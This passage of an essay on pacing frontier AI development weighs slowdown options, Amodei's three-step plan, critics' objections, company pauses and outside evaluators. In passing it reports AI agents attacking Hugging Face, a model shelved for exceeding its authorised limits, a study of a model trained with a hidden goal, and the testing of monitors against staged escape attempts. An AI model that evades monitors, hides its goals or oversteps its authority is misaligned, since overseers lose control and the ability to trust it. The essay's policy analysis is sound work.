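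On 30 November, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that would begin with whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behavior. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would give rival companies a common scale, but two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what further training has taught them to do, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

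These measures take time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says its new security standards have caused long delays to its research. In November OpenAI said the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but make it more confident that it can proceed safely.

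## Can developers slow down and still meet the duty?

An imperfect duty to benefit people leaves a developer room to go more slowly. But some patients will die in the meantime, and a company can talk about caution while changing very little. Whether a slower developer still meets its duty depends on which benefits it holds back and how it uses the time.

### Between full speed and a halt

Developers have several choices short of stopping altogether.

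| Option | Benefits that continue | Benefits that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing: develop more slowly, without stopping | All uses of existing models, and new abilities at longer intervals | Anything that needs a stronger model |
| Conditional pause: stop until safeguards are good enough | All uses of existing models | Anything that needs the next model, for as long as the safeguards take |
| Restricted release: finish a model but limit who may use it | Whatever the chosen users, such as hospitals, do with it | Everyone else's use of it |
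| Differential development: speed up protective and beneficial uses, slow down dangerous ones | Vaccines, specialised medical tools and software repair, perhaps sooner than otherwise | Uses that depend on broad general abilities |
| Indefinite halt | All uses of existing models | Anything that only a stronger model could do |

None of these ways of slowing down takes away a model that people already use. During a pause, Penda's clinicians could keep learning when to trust their AI tool, and drug companies could keep using AI to plan trials. But a pause would delay help for people who need something that existing models can't do.

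Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each developer work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster. A developer could break the promise only to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". That exception is reasonable, but most developers seem to think their rivals are less careful, so someone outside the companies would have to judge when it applies.

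Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, seems to prefer restricted release. He said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Restricting release would hinder criminals, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI. It also would not slow a company that uses its unreleased model to build the next one. The public would wait longer for the benefits while the danger of losing control grew as fast as before.

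In 2022, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues proposed differential technology development. They argue that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Governments already subsidise wind and solar power to replace coal sooner. Funders could likewise speed up technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it or replace it, while delaying the dangerous one.

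Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favor technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters against airborne disease and software that is harder to hack. In January 2025 he proposed a fallback in case legal liability proved too weak, which would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time.

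Differential development suits the duty to benefit people, because protective technologies such as vaccines are also benefits. It is harder to apply to general models, whose useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Anthropic's block on biology questions in Fable 5, for example, hindered cancer researchers. Checking who is asking may work better than blocking a subject, since a developer can give a registered laboratory answers that it refuses to strangers. Safety research can also speed up the technology it was supposed to restrain. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on human feedback, partly to make it follow people's intentions, and the method later helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell.

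### A year or two for safety

Dario Amodei used to think slowing down was pointless. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that when a public letter called for a pause in 2023, nobody could say what developers would do with the time. Models were too weak then to act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so testing their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

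He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Safety researchers also have plenty to study in current models. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and developers used that time to advance alignment.

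His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
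3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Evaluators make it possible to check other promises, as supervisors do inside large banks, but they don't slow development by themselves. An agreement among companies would slow it, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

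By Amodei's own figures, American companies can't gain a year or two alone. In his November sequel, he writes that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. If American companies reached a dangerous threshold two years late and Chinese companies kept to their schedule, the Chinese would get there at least a year earlier. Amodei therefore also wants restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. For his plan to gain two years, these measures would have to lengthen the lead a great deal or China would have to slow down too, though neither is needed to gain a few months.

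Employees of AI companies had already asked for something similar in a July 2026 open letter. They called for government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, A News reports. Eight days later, OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be careful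 without losing ground to its rivals.

### Objections from both sides

Donald Trump refused to slow down because he wants to win the race with China. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected to Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. A slowdown that bound both countries equally would roughly preserve America's lead, so it would be better for the United States than Trump suggests. It would also give China a real reason to complain, especially since Amodei would combine it with controls on chips.

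Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also opposed the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the companies in the race, and a slower race could reduce its sales. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back without an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so if it might lose first place.

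Slowing down could also protect the companies already in front. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that when only firms with large legal teams can follow the rules, those firms get to write them and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop development. That worry is fair, because a government could use this power to punish companies it dislikes. Publishing the criteria for stopping development and letting companies appeal to the courts would reduce that danger but not remove it.

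His worry about small firms is weaker, since Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Whether the law would protect the leaders from one another depends on its details. Suppose one company is six months ahead and has to spend four months proving that its next model is safe. Its rival cuts the lead to two months in that time, but if the rival then needs four months to prove its own model safe, the lead returns to six. If the leader had to publish its safety methods, the rival might need only one month and end up three months behind. So a rule that makes companies share safety research is less likely to entrench the leader.

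Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now writes that federal law should set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft law from Anthropic that became known in October sought to override state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive's essays propose.

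A careful developer might also fear that slowing down would reduce its influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He thinks a company has more influence on the others when it leads. But he concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so a developer that gave up first place would keep some of its influence.

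Olle Häggström thinks pacing is far too little. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, and said the driver had to stop. After reading the sequel, Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

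Slowing down doesn't help if developers still can't tell where the danger begins. Amodei answers that they can learn this by studying their models, and that their choices determine how large the risk is. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would realise this in time. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined. Such a pause would remove only one of Amodei's objections to pausing, that authoritarian states might get ahead. His other objections are that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely.

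### What the companies did

Developers have weakened some of their promises to pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and said it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception could apply even when those competitors are as careful as Anthropic, unlike Forethought's, which applies only when a rival is demonstrably less careful.

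Yet both leading companies stopped some work that year when things went wrong. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

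OpenAI says it lost ground to its competitors because of the September pause. At the time, it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The pause seems to have been short, since GPT-6.2 Astra existed by the end of November. Diario TI reports that this model was in the company's high category for self-improvement.

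Anthropic's next delay was different because, according to the company, no accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continue. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is also moving well over 100 people into safety and security work and has held back the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

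Outsiders cannot easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its share filing of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But the company kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

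On 5 November, METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published findings that are awkward for Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI itself and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Most of the period came before Amodei's essay, so the report doesn't show that he ignored his own advice.

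At 1.9 times its old rate of progress, Anthropic could stop work for about 25 weeks a year and still make as much progress as it used to. A complete six-week halt would therefore cancel about a quarter of the year's extra progress, and the six-week delay will cancel less because other research continues.

Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six such waits would total 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, for example, going without it for 14 days delays progress by a little over two days.

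Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. With a 90-day delay, a developer would lose 15 days of progress with the same model, and 45 with one that doubled the speed of research. This is useful because the developer loses little after a small improvement and much more after a sudden leap, when people most need time to study the new model. A 14-day delay would make little difference in either case.

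### Outside evaluators and the law

Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise to admit outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and they may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, because both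 have trade secrets to protect.

METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace shows both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public risk report, which would have been the only account available without outside reviewers, understated how much development was speeding up.

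But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but a government inspector bound by confidentiality could check the evidence without publishing it. Until someone does, readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

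Little of this is binding. Companies that signed the White House accord in September voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's November proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce its limits or what governments would do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with that law and keeps another as its main policy, which suggests a company can satisfy a reporting rule without changing much.

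Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. The law he now proposes would let regulators block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. He would rather they act when a model reaches a capability threshold than cap computing power. METR's finding supports this preference, since a rule that limited computing power to its old growth rate would have missed Anthropic's acceleration.

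But capability thresholds need a measure that everyone trusts, and Amodei proposes no specific values. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, isn't ready for this use. InfoCom reports that Pachocki concedes the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

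### What a gained year has to produce

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a year's delay has to reduce it by about a fifteenth, which is too small a change for any test to detect. Developers therefore need measurable results that would plausibly make a catastrophe less likely.

Testing people's ability to find planted faults would be more informative than counting effort. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that count doesn't measure how many are left, and a thief may need only one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. Repeating the exercise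 before and after a pause, with new hidden goals and stronger models, would show whether researchers were getting better at finding them.

Developers could test their monitors in the same way. Suppose that monitors miss 10 percent of staged escape attempts when a pause begins, and a year's work cuts that to 5 percent. Testers would need about 430 attempts before the pause and another 430 after it to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the improvement. A company that runs more than a thousand agents at once could manage that many.

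The monitors also have to work on the next model, and OpenAI says that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If a stronger model would raise the share of missed escapes from 10 percent to 15, a year's work that lowers the share by a third only brings it back to 10 percent. That work is useful, but the new model is still more dangerous than the old one if it can do more damage when it escapes.

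Amodei wants the time for public debate as well as research. Progress in the debate is easier to check than progress in research, because anyone can see at the end of the year whether Congress has given someone the power to stop a dangerous training run.

Developers should publish their targets before a pause starts and let outside evaluators decide whether they have met them. Otherwise a company under pressure from investors can declare them met whenever a rival gets too close. Developers should also decide in advance what to do if they miss the targets after a year. If monitors are no better by then despite serious work, an advocate of speed will say that more waiting is useless and the company should go ahead, while Häggström will say that it has to stop. A promise to pause until a model is safe therefore means little unless the developer also says which of these it will do if the pause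 fails.
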